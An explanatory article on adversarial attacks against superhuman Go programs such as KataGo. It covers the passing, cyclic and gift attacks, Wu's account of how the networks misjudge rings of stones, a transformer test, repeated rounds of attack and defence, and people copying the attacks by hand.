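# Adversarial attacks on superhuman Go programs and what they show about AI robustness

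## How a weak program was trained to beat a superhuman one

Computers have played the two-player board game Go better than people since 2016. In March of that year, the program AlphaGo beat the world champion Lee Sedol four games to one, as Tseng recounts in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), and later programs are stronger still. In 2022 and 2023, a team from MIT, UC Berkeley and FAR AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, built a program that plays Go about as well as a beginner but beats KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, in nearly every game. Researchers call this an adversarial attack. The attacking program, the *adversary*, steers one specific opponent, the *victim*, into positions it handles badly.

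The result interests people who don't play Go because it separates a system's average-case performance, against ordinary opponents, from its worst-case performance, against an opponent looking for its weakest point. KataGo's average-case performance is far beyond any human's.

### The rules that matter here

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed. A stone's *liberties* are the empty points next to it along the lines. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, and then removes the whole group from the board.

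A group that encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both and cannot legally or usefully fill either one first. Go players call such a group alive. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is dead, even while it is still on the board, because the opponent can capture it at leisure, though good players often don't bother. Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups are alive long before any capture.

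A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side gets one point for each of its stones on the board and for each empty intersection that only its stones surround. White also gets a bonus for moving second. In the experiments below the bonus is 6.5 points, and the half point rules out draws.

Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting the score. Programs cannot make such agreements, so computer matches commonly use Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone left on the board as alive. If one dead stone is left inside the opponent's territory, the empty points around it border both colours and neither player scores them. To score those points, the opponent has to capture the stone before the game ends.

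### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network has two outputs. The *policy network* gives a probability for each possible next move, and the *value network* estimates who will win. KataGo is about as strong as a weak professional even when it plays from the policy network alone.

KataGo normally also looks ahead by tree search. From the current position, the search follows a sequence of possible moves, favouring those that have turned out well so far and those that the policy network rates highly. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position, evaluates it with the network and updates the averages along the path, then starts again from the current position. Each pass is a *visit*, and after its allotted visits KataGo picks a move, strongly favouring the one it has explored most. More visits mean stronger play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in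 *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, estimated that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they estimated that it was over 600 Elo points above the top human, a lead that corresponds to an expected win rate of about 97%.

KataGo learned all this by *self-play*, playing games against itself, as Wu described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). The policy network learns to predict the moves that the search settles on, and the value network learns to predict the winner. Because the search plays somewhat better than the policy network alone, this training improves the policy, which improves the next round of search. After 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs, KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked,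 the strongest with a reliable rating in 2022, had far more training, equivalent to at least 15,881 days of computing on one Nvidia V100 GPU.

### Why self-play looked safe

In theory, self-play should protect a program against attack, because its opponent is a copy of itself that is rewarded for exploiting any weakness. In an idealised version, each player always gives the best possible answer to the average of the opponent's past play. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this process provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. A player at equilibrium cannot be exploited. Real training only approximates this process, because Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions and a program that plays itself trains only on the kinds of position that its own play produces.

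Another reason for confidence was that skill in Go seemed largely *transitive*, meaning that one can rank players so that the higher-ranked beat the lower-ranked. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard counterexample, because its three moves beat each other in a cycle. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) pictured games such as Go as a spinning top, where height is playing strength and width is the number of such cycles at that strength. The top narrows towards its tip, so there should be few cycles among players as strong as KataGo.

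*Exploitability* puts a number on the worst case. For a player π it is

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v,$$

where u(π′, π) is the average result that an opponent π′ gets against π, and v is the value of the game, the result under perfect play by both sides. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let the players alternate colours. Neither then has a built-in advantage, so v is 0.5, a 50% win rate. Nobody can compute the best response to KataGo, but any opponent supplies a lower bound, because the best response must do at least as well. An adversary that wins 97.3% of its games therefore shows an exploitability of at least 97.3 − 50 = 47.3 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

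A high win rate against KataGo doesn't by itself prove that KataGo has a blind spot. A much better Go player would also win nearly every game, and that would be progress in computer Go rather than an attack. Wang and colleagues therefore also tracked how much training the adversary needed, and looked for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to players KataGo beats.

### Training the adversary

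The method came from work on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries against robot players that had learned by self-play. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in a contorted heap. It won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker, after training for less than 3% as many steps as the runner. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against it, so the runner had been losing because of the posture it saw. These robots were well below human skill, and perhaps only clumsy players fail this way, so the superhuman KataGo was a much harder test.

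Wang and colleagues gave their adversary *gray-box access*, which meant it could run the victim's network on any position and see the output, but could not read the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this kind of access to it. The victim's network did not change throughout, and during games the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

KataGo had trained by playing against itself. The adversary instead trained by playing against the victim, a frozen version of KataGo, in a procedure the team called *victim-play*. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Its network was small, using about 1/48 as much computation per position as the victim's. It started from random weights, since copying KataGo's would have broken the gray-box rule. A random start also encourages the search for unusual weaknesses,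 whereas a copy would tend towards good ordinary Go.

A random player loses every game to KataGo, though, and learns little about winning from those losses. To reduce this problem, the team also trained the network to predict other things, such as who would own each point at the end of the game, so it could still learn something from lost games. They also used a curriculum of networks that KataGo's developers publish from throughout its training. The adversary began against an early network and moved to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed 50%.

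The adversary looks ahead too, with a tree search that Wang and colleagues modified. In a position x where the adversary is to move, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha \, \hat\pi(c \mid x) \, \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here V̄(c) is the average estimated value, for the adversary, of the positions explored so far beyond c. π̂(c | x) is the probability that the adversary's own policy network gives to the move from x to c. S is the number of explored positions from a given point downwards in the search tree, and α sets the weight on exploration. S and V̄ exclude positions where the victim is to move, unless the game ends there.

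Suppose α is 1 and S(x) is 101, so the square root is 10. A move with average value 0.60, probability 0.5 and 80 explored positions scores 0.60 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.66. Another move with average value 0.50, probability 0.2 and 9 explored positions scores 0.50 + 0.2 × 10/10 = 0.70, so the search tries it next. As the count for a move grows, its exploration bonus shrinks and its score depends mostly on its average value.

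The adversary's search uses nearly the same formula as KataGo's own. The important difference is that it samples KataGo's replies from the probabilities given by KataGo's policy network. An ordinary search assumes the opponent will look for the strongest reply, so it rejects any trap that a good player would escape. The modified search favors a trap if KataGo tends to fall into it, even if a beginner would easily avoid it.

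This exactly models a victim that plays without search but underestimates one that searches. A recursive variant corrects this by running a full search for the victim at every position where the victim is to move, which increases the adversary's computation by a factor equal to the victim's search budget. The team therefore trained with the non-recursive version and used the recursive one mainly to see how much a more accurate model of the victim would help.

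The team said none of this was a conceptual breakthrough. *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), by Finbarr Timbers and colleagues, had used the same central idea, which was to train an adversary against a fixed opponent and have it use that opponent's policy in its own search. Its adversary won about 90% of games against a replica of AlphaZero (AlphaGo's successor) that played without search, and about 65% when the replica searched with 800 visits. The replica was private, so outsiders could not test it, and Wang and colleagues could only estimate that its strength was somewhere between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman. KataGo is public, so others could check its strength and its failures.

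### The passing attack

The first successful adversary won by ending games early. The game records in FAR AI's *Pass attack* follow one pattern. The adversary takes a corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, and places a few weak stones in KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary scores points for its corner, while its leftover stones keep KataGo's much larger territory from counting.

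The attack beat KataGo without search in 1,047 of 1,048 games, or 99.9%. Training took 20.4 V100 GPU days, 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted an average winning margin of 134.5 points, when it was one move from losing by an average of 86 points.

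The adversary's win rate fell to 15.3% when KataGo used just 8 visits of search per move. The recursive variant won 87.8% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. These figures come from the revised paper. The 2022 version gave a win rate of 54% at 64 visits, but KataGo's creator, David Wu, at first could not reproduce the wins with any amount of search.

Go players objected instead that the adversary had won on a scoring technicality, against a program that was sensibly playing by human rules. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong that shares the paper's title, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, several commenters pointed out that any human would call the scattered stones dead and award KataGo the game.

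The charge is weak. KataGo's network receives the rules as an input, and it had trained under the ones used in these matches. Wu estimated that they made up a few per cent of its training, or 10 to 20 per cent if one includes rule sets with small differences that don't matter here. The rules remove dead stones automatically only when the groups around them could survive any number of enemy moves in a row, and KataGo had not secured its territory to that standard. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass early for the convenience of human opponents. A program following human rules would keep passing however long it searched, whereas KataGo stops passing as soon as its search finds the score. At least one critic in the thread withdrew the claim after checking the definitions.

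A narrower objection still holds. The policy network is meant to propose moves for the search to check. Hardly anyone runs KataGo with so few visits, so a failure that disappears at 32 visits has little practical importance for most users.

Wang and colleagues responded by patching KataGo to block the trick and then attacking it again. The patch prevents KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside territory that is secure by the strict standard above. The passing adversary lost every game against the patched program.

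### The cyclic attack

The second round of training produced a different and much more serious exploit. This adversary gets KataGo to build a closed ring of stones, then captures the whole ring while KataGo's value network still predicts a comfortable win for KataGo. The result can't be attributed to scoring, because the stones are actually captured. In the games in FAR AI's *Cyclic attack*, the adversary wins with both colours, usually by more than 100 points.

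The curriculum was longer this time. It started with a tiny early network and moved up to the full-strength 2022 network, playing without search. It then repeatedly doubled that network's visits, up to 131,072 per move. The adversary now needed a 75% win rate at each step.

The patch could have caused the new weakness, and this was a real risk. In a side experiment another adversary beat the patched KataGo by setting up standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, so that a player who may not pass is stuck. Against the unpatched program that trick failed. The cyclic adversary passed the same check. At 4,096 visits it won 95.7% of games against the patched network and 97.3% against the original, the headline figure of Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Against the original 2022 network, with the adversary using 600 visits per move,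 the results were:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Implied exploitability, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | 50 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 47.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% | 32 |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% | 22 |

More search helps KataGo, but slowly. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, and KataGo still loses most of its games. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, with 95% confidence intervals of about 69% to 91% and 58% to 84%, so the drop between them could be luck. The ten-million-visit games also used 1,024 parallel search threads to finish in reasonable time, which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits.

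Training the adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU days, or 14% of the computation used to train its victim, KataGo, although the adversary played less than 2% as many games. Most of that computation went to running the victim, which searches deeply. An earlier snapshot of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of games against the patched network at 4,096 visits. The original KataGo needed only 513 GPU days to overtake the superhuman programs of 2019, less than a quarter of what it took to train this adversary, which plays at a beginner's level.

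The adversaries play Go at a beginner's level. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, won both games against the cyclic adversary in FAR AI's *Human games*, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points each time. The team then put the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month, where it played over 2,300 games against the public and settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. Its search assumed that these people would play like KataGo, which may have weakened its play. The researchers doubt that a better model of its opponents would have changed much, because their adversaries often failed even against other versions of KataGo. For example, the passing adversary, trained to beat the 2022 network, won only about 22% of games against an older and weaker one.

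The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. This is a rock-paper-scissors cycle that includes a superhuman player, and the spinning-top picture predicts few such cycles at that level of skill. The cycle also violates an assumption behind the estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits. That estimate comes from chaining Elo comparisons from one program to the next, which assumes that strength is transitive. The assumption works well enough for ordinary opponents, but a rating built this way doesn't reveal a weakness to an opponent like the cyclic adversary.

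## Why the programs misjudge rings of stones, and how people exploit it

The cyclic adversary plays like a beginner for most of a game. It gives away territory, lets KataGo take over the centre, and then wins through a single capture. An expert player who worked with Wang and colleagues analysed one of these games move by move. The adversary played White against KataGo, which had the passing patch switched on and used 1,600 visits per move.

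### One game, from bait to capture

Before move 10, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90%. That was reasonable, since White had opened poorly and a strong human would have liked Black's position just as much. At move 20, White began building the bait, a small square group in one quarter of the board that an ordinary player would consider dead. White's other stones mostly stayed near the edges, which left the centre to Black. Wang and colleagues suspect that giving Black the centre helps White later, because KataGo tends not to answer moves in areas where it is already strong.

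At move 74, the dead-looking stones came into play. Over the next hundred or so moves, Black's stones formed a connected ring around the bait, while White slowly surrounded the ring from outside. With white stones both inside and outside it, the ring could live only by making two eyes, connecting to a safe black group or capturing some of the white stones around it.

Until White played move 189, KataGo, as Black, could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. It missed the saving moves, although they were simple and the expert thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found them. After move 189 Black could not recover, though play continued for another 109 moves.

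In games like this, KataGo's forecast of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues scored the forecasts by cross-entropy, which is −ln p when the network gave probability p to the actual result. A 50% forecast scores 0.69, and a 99% forecast for the losing side scores 4.6. In the games KataGo lost, its cross-entropy stayed well above its normal level in self-play until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. The adversary's value network was less confident in these games, and its forecasts changed much more slowly.

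The adversary sometimes fails to capture the ring. In ten lost games that the expert examined, it had always built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, it could have captured the ring immediately or one move later but didn't. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but mostly with tidying-up moves that a player with a large lead would make anyway, so it is hard to tell whether KataGo had detected the danger.

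### Why looking ahead rarely saves the ring

KataGo's tree search can miss a blunder that a novice would avoid, because it evaluates each new position with the same value network that misjudges the ring. The search detects the danger only if it follows a line as far as the capture, or at least to a position where the network recognises the threat. Whether KataGo sees the danger in time therefore depends on how many moves lie between its last chance to save the ring and the capture.

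Wang and colleagues tested whether more search would correct KataGo's mistakes, using ten games it had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. In each game, an expert found the last position from which KataGo could still have won, and the team reran the search there with more visits. At the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions. It found a winning move in five positions at 50,000 visits and in eight at 500,000.

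More search helps KataGo against a fixed set of traps, but the adversary kept training against versions that searched more deeply, and its traps got longer. In a sample of 25 wins by the earlier adversary, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. In 25 wins by the fully trained adversary against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

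### Wu's explanation

KataGo's network is *convolutional*. Each layer updates every point on the board mainly from the points right next to it, so information about a group's liberties and eyes has to travel along the group one step at a time. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested to Wang and colleagues that when a group forms a ring, the network can't detect that the information has returned to where it started, so it counts the same liberties repeatedly and rates the ring as very safe.

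In a simplified model, each stone in a line adds its own liberties to the total it receives from one neighbor and passes the sum to the next, in both directions. Every stone can then work out the correct total for the group. If the line closes into a ring, the sums keep circulating, so a ring with six liberties appears to have twelve after two laps and eighteen after three.

Wu also blamed the convolutional design in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by the user RobertJasiek, who objected that this was guesswork about a black box. Wu replied, "Definitely it's not proven!", and then gave his evidence. KataGo's network produces a map predicting who will own each point at the end of the game, and therefore which groups will survive. Wu edited positions by hand, adding or removing a liberty, an eye or a connection, and watched how the map changed. The large error appeared when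 he added a connection that closed a group into a ring, but not when a group surrounded another without closing up. Years earlier, he had also trained networks with too few layers for information to cross the board. In those networks he could see how far information about an eye travelled along a group. Beyond that distance, the network no longer rated the group's stones as definitely alive.

Wu concluded that his account was probably broadly right. His edits are good evidence that the ring shape itself triggers the error, but weaker evidence for double counting, because other faulty rules could produce the same mistake.

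### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the error in the network's internal activity. They built pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two, with the ring closed in one and broken in the other. The same groups lived or died in both positions and the best move was the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two very differently.

The team then compared the network's activations on the two positions, layer by layer. Each layer consists of *channels*, which are grids of numbers covering the board. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board, and earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels stood out when the team held the position fixed and compared KataGo with a later version trained on ring positions. In a control pair where both positions had an already broken ring, the channels showed nothing unusual.

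These channels may carry the wrong verdict without helping to produce it. In one pair, where the ring was safe in any case, the difference was fainter, as one would expect if the channels tracked how safe the network rates the group. The networks with and without ring training also began to diverge before layer 26, most clearly from around layer 21, so the root of the problem may lie earlier. Altering these channels directly would provide stronger evidence. If KataGo then judged rings correctly, that would show that the channels contribute to the error.

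### The transformer test

If convolution causes the problem, a strong program without it should judge rings correctly. No such program existed, so Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built one for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They kept the training similar to KataGo's but replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, in which any point on the board can exchange information with any other in a single layer, so information about a liberty doesn't have to pass around the ring stone by stone.

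Training took 563 V100 GPU days. The team estimates that with 32,768 visits per move, the program plays at the level of the best humans. FAR AI's *Vision transformer* gives the records of three games against professionals, in which the program used 65,536 visits. It beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, and split two games with Ryan Li, a 4-dan. Its loss to Li began in the "flying dagger", a very complicated corner opening that has long troubled Go programs. Li agreed to avoid that opening in the rematch and lost by four points.

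The transformer misjudged rings too. The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. In one of these games, the adversary claimed the centre at move 17, the transformer completed the ring at move 248, and by move 283 the ring could no longer be saved. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, also beat the transformer himself at 65,536 visits.

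So removing convolution doesn't remove the weakness. Wu could still be right about how the error arises in KataGo, since a transformer could learn a similar faulty rule even though its design doesn't favour one. Tseng and colleagues also don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would do better.

### Self-play as the remaining suspect

KataGo, the transformer and the other open programs with this weakness all learned by self-play, which Tseng and colleagues call "a likely remaining candidate" for the cause. Self-play could fail to correct the weakness because rings are rare in normal play, and a program that wrongly rates them as safe has little reason to attack one. Its opponent is a copy that makes the same mistake, so few games end with the capture that would correct it.

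The evidence is circumstantial, though. It comes from ruling out one alternative with one transformer, and Tseng and colleagues say that the fault could lie in deep learning more generally. Rarity can't be the whole explanation either, because KataGo remained vulnerable after its developer added ring positions to its training. A direct test would need an equally strong program that had learned some other way, and none of the attacked programs qualifies.

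Nim, a much simpler game, provides some support. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes a paper in the journal *Machine Learning* that uses Nim as an example of a category of games where AlphaGo-style training fails. Two players take turns removing matchsticks from a pyramid of rows until one of them has no legal move. In the version where that player loses, Nim has a short, complete solution. If the number of matchsticks in each row is written in binary, the player to move is losing exactly when every binary place contains an even number of ones. With rows of 1, 3, 5 and 7, the numbers are 001, 011, 101 and 111. Every column has an even number of ones, so the first player loses against correct play.

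The Nim result shows that self-play can miss something even when the correct rule fits in a sentence, so the simplicity of ring captures doesn't rule out self-play as the cause of the Go programs' errors. But it doesn't show that self-play is the cause, because the two games differ. In Nim, one matchstick anywhere can change who wins, while the Go programs' errors involve one uncommon shape.

### Other programs share the weakness

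Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic adversary against two other programs without retraining it, so its search still modeled the opponent as KataGo. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. Those rates are low, but Tseng points out that the best human players would struggle to win even 1% of games against these programs. An adversary trained against either program would probably do much better.

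Wu wrote in the forum thread that the problem with rings was first noticed "in like 2020 or 2021". He had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, MiniGo at the time, and all of them made the same mistake. Wang and colleagues didn't know about the weakness when they trained their adversary, but their search found it, along with a previously unknown way to reliably produce positions that trigger it and win with them.

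### People learn the trick

Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the attack without a computer's help. First he builds a small group for the program to surround. Then he surrounds the program's surrounding stones and makes their capture certain before the program reacts. He also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

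Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, a level at which even top professionals normally lose. In the KataGo game, he had set the bait by move 36. By move 95, closing the ring was KataGo's best move, so the attack only required KataGo to fail to defend the ring afterwards. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

His longest series was on the KGS server against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest bot available there at the time. He won 14 of 15 games, or 93%. With so few games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to nearly 100%. He also beat the bot after giving it head starts of three, five and nine stones, with one game reported at each handicap. With a nine-stone head start, a professional would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. In the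 nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement of the ring still had many gaps at move 141. The bot could easily have used them to save itself, but it didn't.

The *Financial Times* also reported the score of 14 out of 15 in February 2023. RobertJasiek complained that the article left it unclear which program had lost, but the figure matches the KGS series. Tseng dates Pelrine's defeat of KataGo to 2022, which is compatible with the article's date because the newspaper was reporting on games from a study already under way.

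Another poster in the thread recalled that a 5 kyu player, a middling amateur, had reported a successful attack on a different server about two months earlier. Other players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent.

### What an ordinary match looks like

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, won two of three games against KataGo. He started each game with two black stones on the board, an advantage worth about 17 points according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, plus 30 seconds a move once they ran out. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

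The Korean reporter 강 (2026), in *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*, described how Shin lost the first game badly after KataGo surprised him early on. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) described the third game as a quiet contest over territory, which matched Shin's stated plan to avoid fights and protect his lead.

Shin seems to have beaten KataGo by playing very good ordinary Go from a head start, and neither account of his wins mentions a ring. His opening in the second game might suggest an exploit, because he played the flying dagger, which had undone the transformer against Li. But Wu had long since added a large collection of its variations to KataGo's training, and according to 羊城晚报, Shin chose it because it fills a lot of the board quickly, which left KataGo less room to catch up. By contrast, Pelrine, an amateur, had given a KataGo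 bot nine stones and won. The comparison is loose, since the KataGo of 2026 had trained on ring positions and Pelrine's opponent was an older version.

A month later Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that the way to beat the best programs is to play dumb, as 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式：“装弱智* (2026) reported. He said that if a player makes messy, senseless-looking moves, the program follows along and is slowly worn down. He called this finding a bug rather than winning on real strength, and said it works even after giving the program nine stones. He also thought he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the trick then.

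Ke's description closely follows the published research, in which a weak program found the attack and people then copied it. The article cites no game in which he used it himself. His claim about AlphaGo is plausible, since AlphaGo combined a convolutional network with self-play, but only its developer could run the program to check.

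## Attempts to defend Go programs, and how they were broken

Tseng and colleagues chose Go as a test case because the ring weakness, once public, looked easy to fix. Novices can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation, and an attacker can only make legal moves. In principle, a Go program can also become harder to exploit without getting weaker, because perfect play is unexploitable, whereas an image classifier may lose ordinary accuracy when researchers train it to resist attack. Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo networks that David Wu had already trained on ring positions, ran an automated defence of their own, and built a vision transformer, which also misjudged rings.

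### Three tests of robustness

Every program loses some games, so a loss alone doesn't show that a program is fragile. Tseng and colleagues set three tests.

The *human* test is whether the program makes losing blunders that a person would avoid. In the precise version, an all-knowing observer can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. The observer chooses when to step in because having to predict a superhuman program's failures would make the person's task much harder. The improvement must be intentional to exclude luck. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, and might remove the bait for a ring without seeing the danger.

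The *training-compute* test measures how much computation it takes to train an adversary that wins a given share of games against the victim. A copy of the victim would win half its games, so the computation used to train the victim is an upper limit on what a 50% win rate requires. An attack is therefore most worrying when it needs only a small fraction of that amount. Experiments can give only an upper limit on the minimum computation needed, because an undiscovered attack may need less.

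The *search* test measures how quickly the victim recovers against an adversary as it gets more visits per move, compared with how quickly it improves against a copy of itself that stays on a fixed number of visits. If the victim needs more extra search to beat a beginner-level adversary than to beat that copy, it is bad at correcting its own mistakes.

None of the defended programs passed the human test. In the cyclic attacks, an amateur who took over from the program in time could usually capture the small group inside the ring before losing the ring. The other two tests gave more mixed results.

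### Training on attack positions

Wu began the first defence in December 2022. He started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from handwritten positions based on the cyclic adversary's strategy, so that KataGo had to play out ring fights it would otherwise rarely meet. He added more positions as online players found new kinds of ring, and the share rose to a few tenths of a per cent.

After the original adversary stopped winning, Wang and colleagues resumed its training against a KataGo network from May 2023 and brought its win rate back up to 47% at 4,096 visits. In *Adversarial policies in Go*, FAR AI contrasts this with the passing attack, which was easy to block.

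The drop from 97% to 47% could also mean that the defence was working but needed more time, since the May 2023 network had trained on rings for only five months. Tseng and colleagues therefore attacked networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which they estimated had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much of this training.

### The gift attack

The December network lost to a new attack that depends on *positional superko*, a rule that no move may recreate an earlier arrangement of stones on the whole board. This attack doesn't need a ring.

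The attack starts when KataGo has a single stone beside an adversary group that is as good as dead. KataGo needlessly adds a second stone next to the first, called the gift, and the adversary captures both with one move. KataGo now needs to capture the stone that took them, but the superko rule forbids this because it would return the board to its position before the gift. KataGo has to play somewhere else, and the adversary's group survives. The gift is a strange move because KataGo would gain nothing from it even without the superko rule.

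KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input marking the moves those rules forbid. Wu found that the network's raw outputs in these positions didn't change when he changed the superko rule. In a comment under *Beyond the Board* on LessWrong, he guessed that the network had overgeneralised. Similar shapes are fairly common in real games, but the stones have usually been played in a different order, so the recapture is legal and the gift does no harm.

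The gift adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the roughly 64 at which this network becomes superhuman, and its training used 6% as much compute as KataGo's. Its win rate drops sharply beyond 1,024 visits. Wu attributes this to the damage coming only two or three moves after the mistake, which lets a modest search find it. Pelrine reproduced the attack by hand against KataGo at one visit per move but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512. He had to make the gift look worth playing without causing KataGo to search that part of the board enough to find what came next.

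### New rings

Cyclic attacks also worked against the December network. Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that had reached a 47% win rate and trained it for several months against successive KataGo releases. It then won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests that Wu's training had made many other shapes ineffective.

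In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the new cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits.

The team then trained the same 47% adversary further against the May network. This took 293 V100 GPU days, about 0.7% of the computation used to train that network. The resulting attack used a bigger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when the team stopped training.

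This bigger ring was also easier for a person to copy. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits with the earlier ring, but with the bigger one he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third try. An extra round of defence hadn't made the next attack harder, at least for human attackers.

Wu's comment gives a plausible reason. Rings differ in size, in whether they have an eye and how big it is, in how many liberties each group has, in whether the group inside is alive, and even in whether they contain another ring, so the number of possible cases is enormous. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them for the network to learn from, and what it learns there doesn't carry over well enough to rings. An adversary finds one or two of the bad cases more or less arbitrarily, and its training doesn't reward it for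 finding others. When Wu adds those cases to the network's training, it still mishandles the rest.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

One way to deal with many bad cases is to keep finding and fixing them. Tseng and colleagues automated this, starting from the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until the victim's win rate levelled off, then froze the victim and trained the adversary against it.

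During the victim's training, 18% of games were against the adversary and 82% were self-play. The victim learns from both players' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so adversary games supplied about 10% of the data. In trial runs, shares of 20% or more often damaged the victim's ordinary play. The damage was small with the chosen mix. At 4,096 visits, the final victim was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original KataGo and still far stronger than any human.

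Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against its current adversary at 256 visits, but it rarely reached 100%, even though it kept facing the same weak strategy. Victims also stayed resistant to earlier adversaries, probably because games from every previous round remained in the training data.

Each new adversary built a different kind of ring. One put a very large group inside it, others put a small one, and the seventh and eighth built inside groups around *kos*, shapes in which the players can capture single stones back and forth. To a person these are all the same trick, and someone who can beat one can almost certainly beat the others. The ninth adversary, which no victim trained against, won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It also won 36% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, though it had never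 trained against that network, so two programs with quite different defences shared part of the same weakness.

Training the ninth adversary took 26% as much compute as training its victim. That figure includes the original adversary and all nine rounds of attack; the last round alone took under 4%. But an outside attacker wouldn't have had the earlier victims to train against, so for a fairer test, the team took a snapshot of the original adversary from before it had discovered rings and trained it directly against the final victim.

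The adversary still learned an attack that targets a ring of the victim's stones. *Beyond the Board* (2024), FAR AI's own account of the work, describes a ring containing "bamboo joints", in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. The joint is normally strong because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can connect the pairs by playing at the other. At the end of the attack, the adversary threatens to split a joint. The victim connects it and loses the entire ring on the next move. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many stones the adversary had left open to capture.

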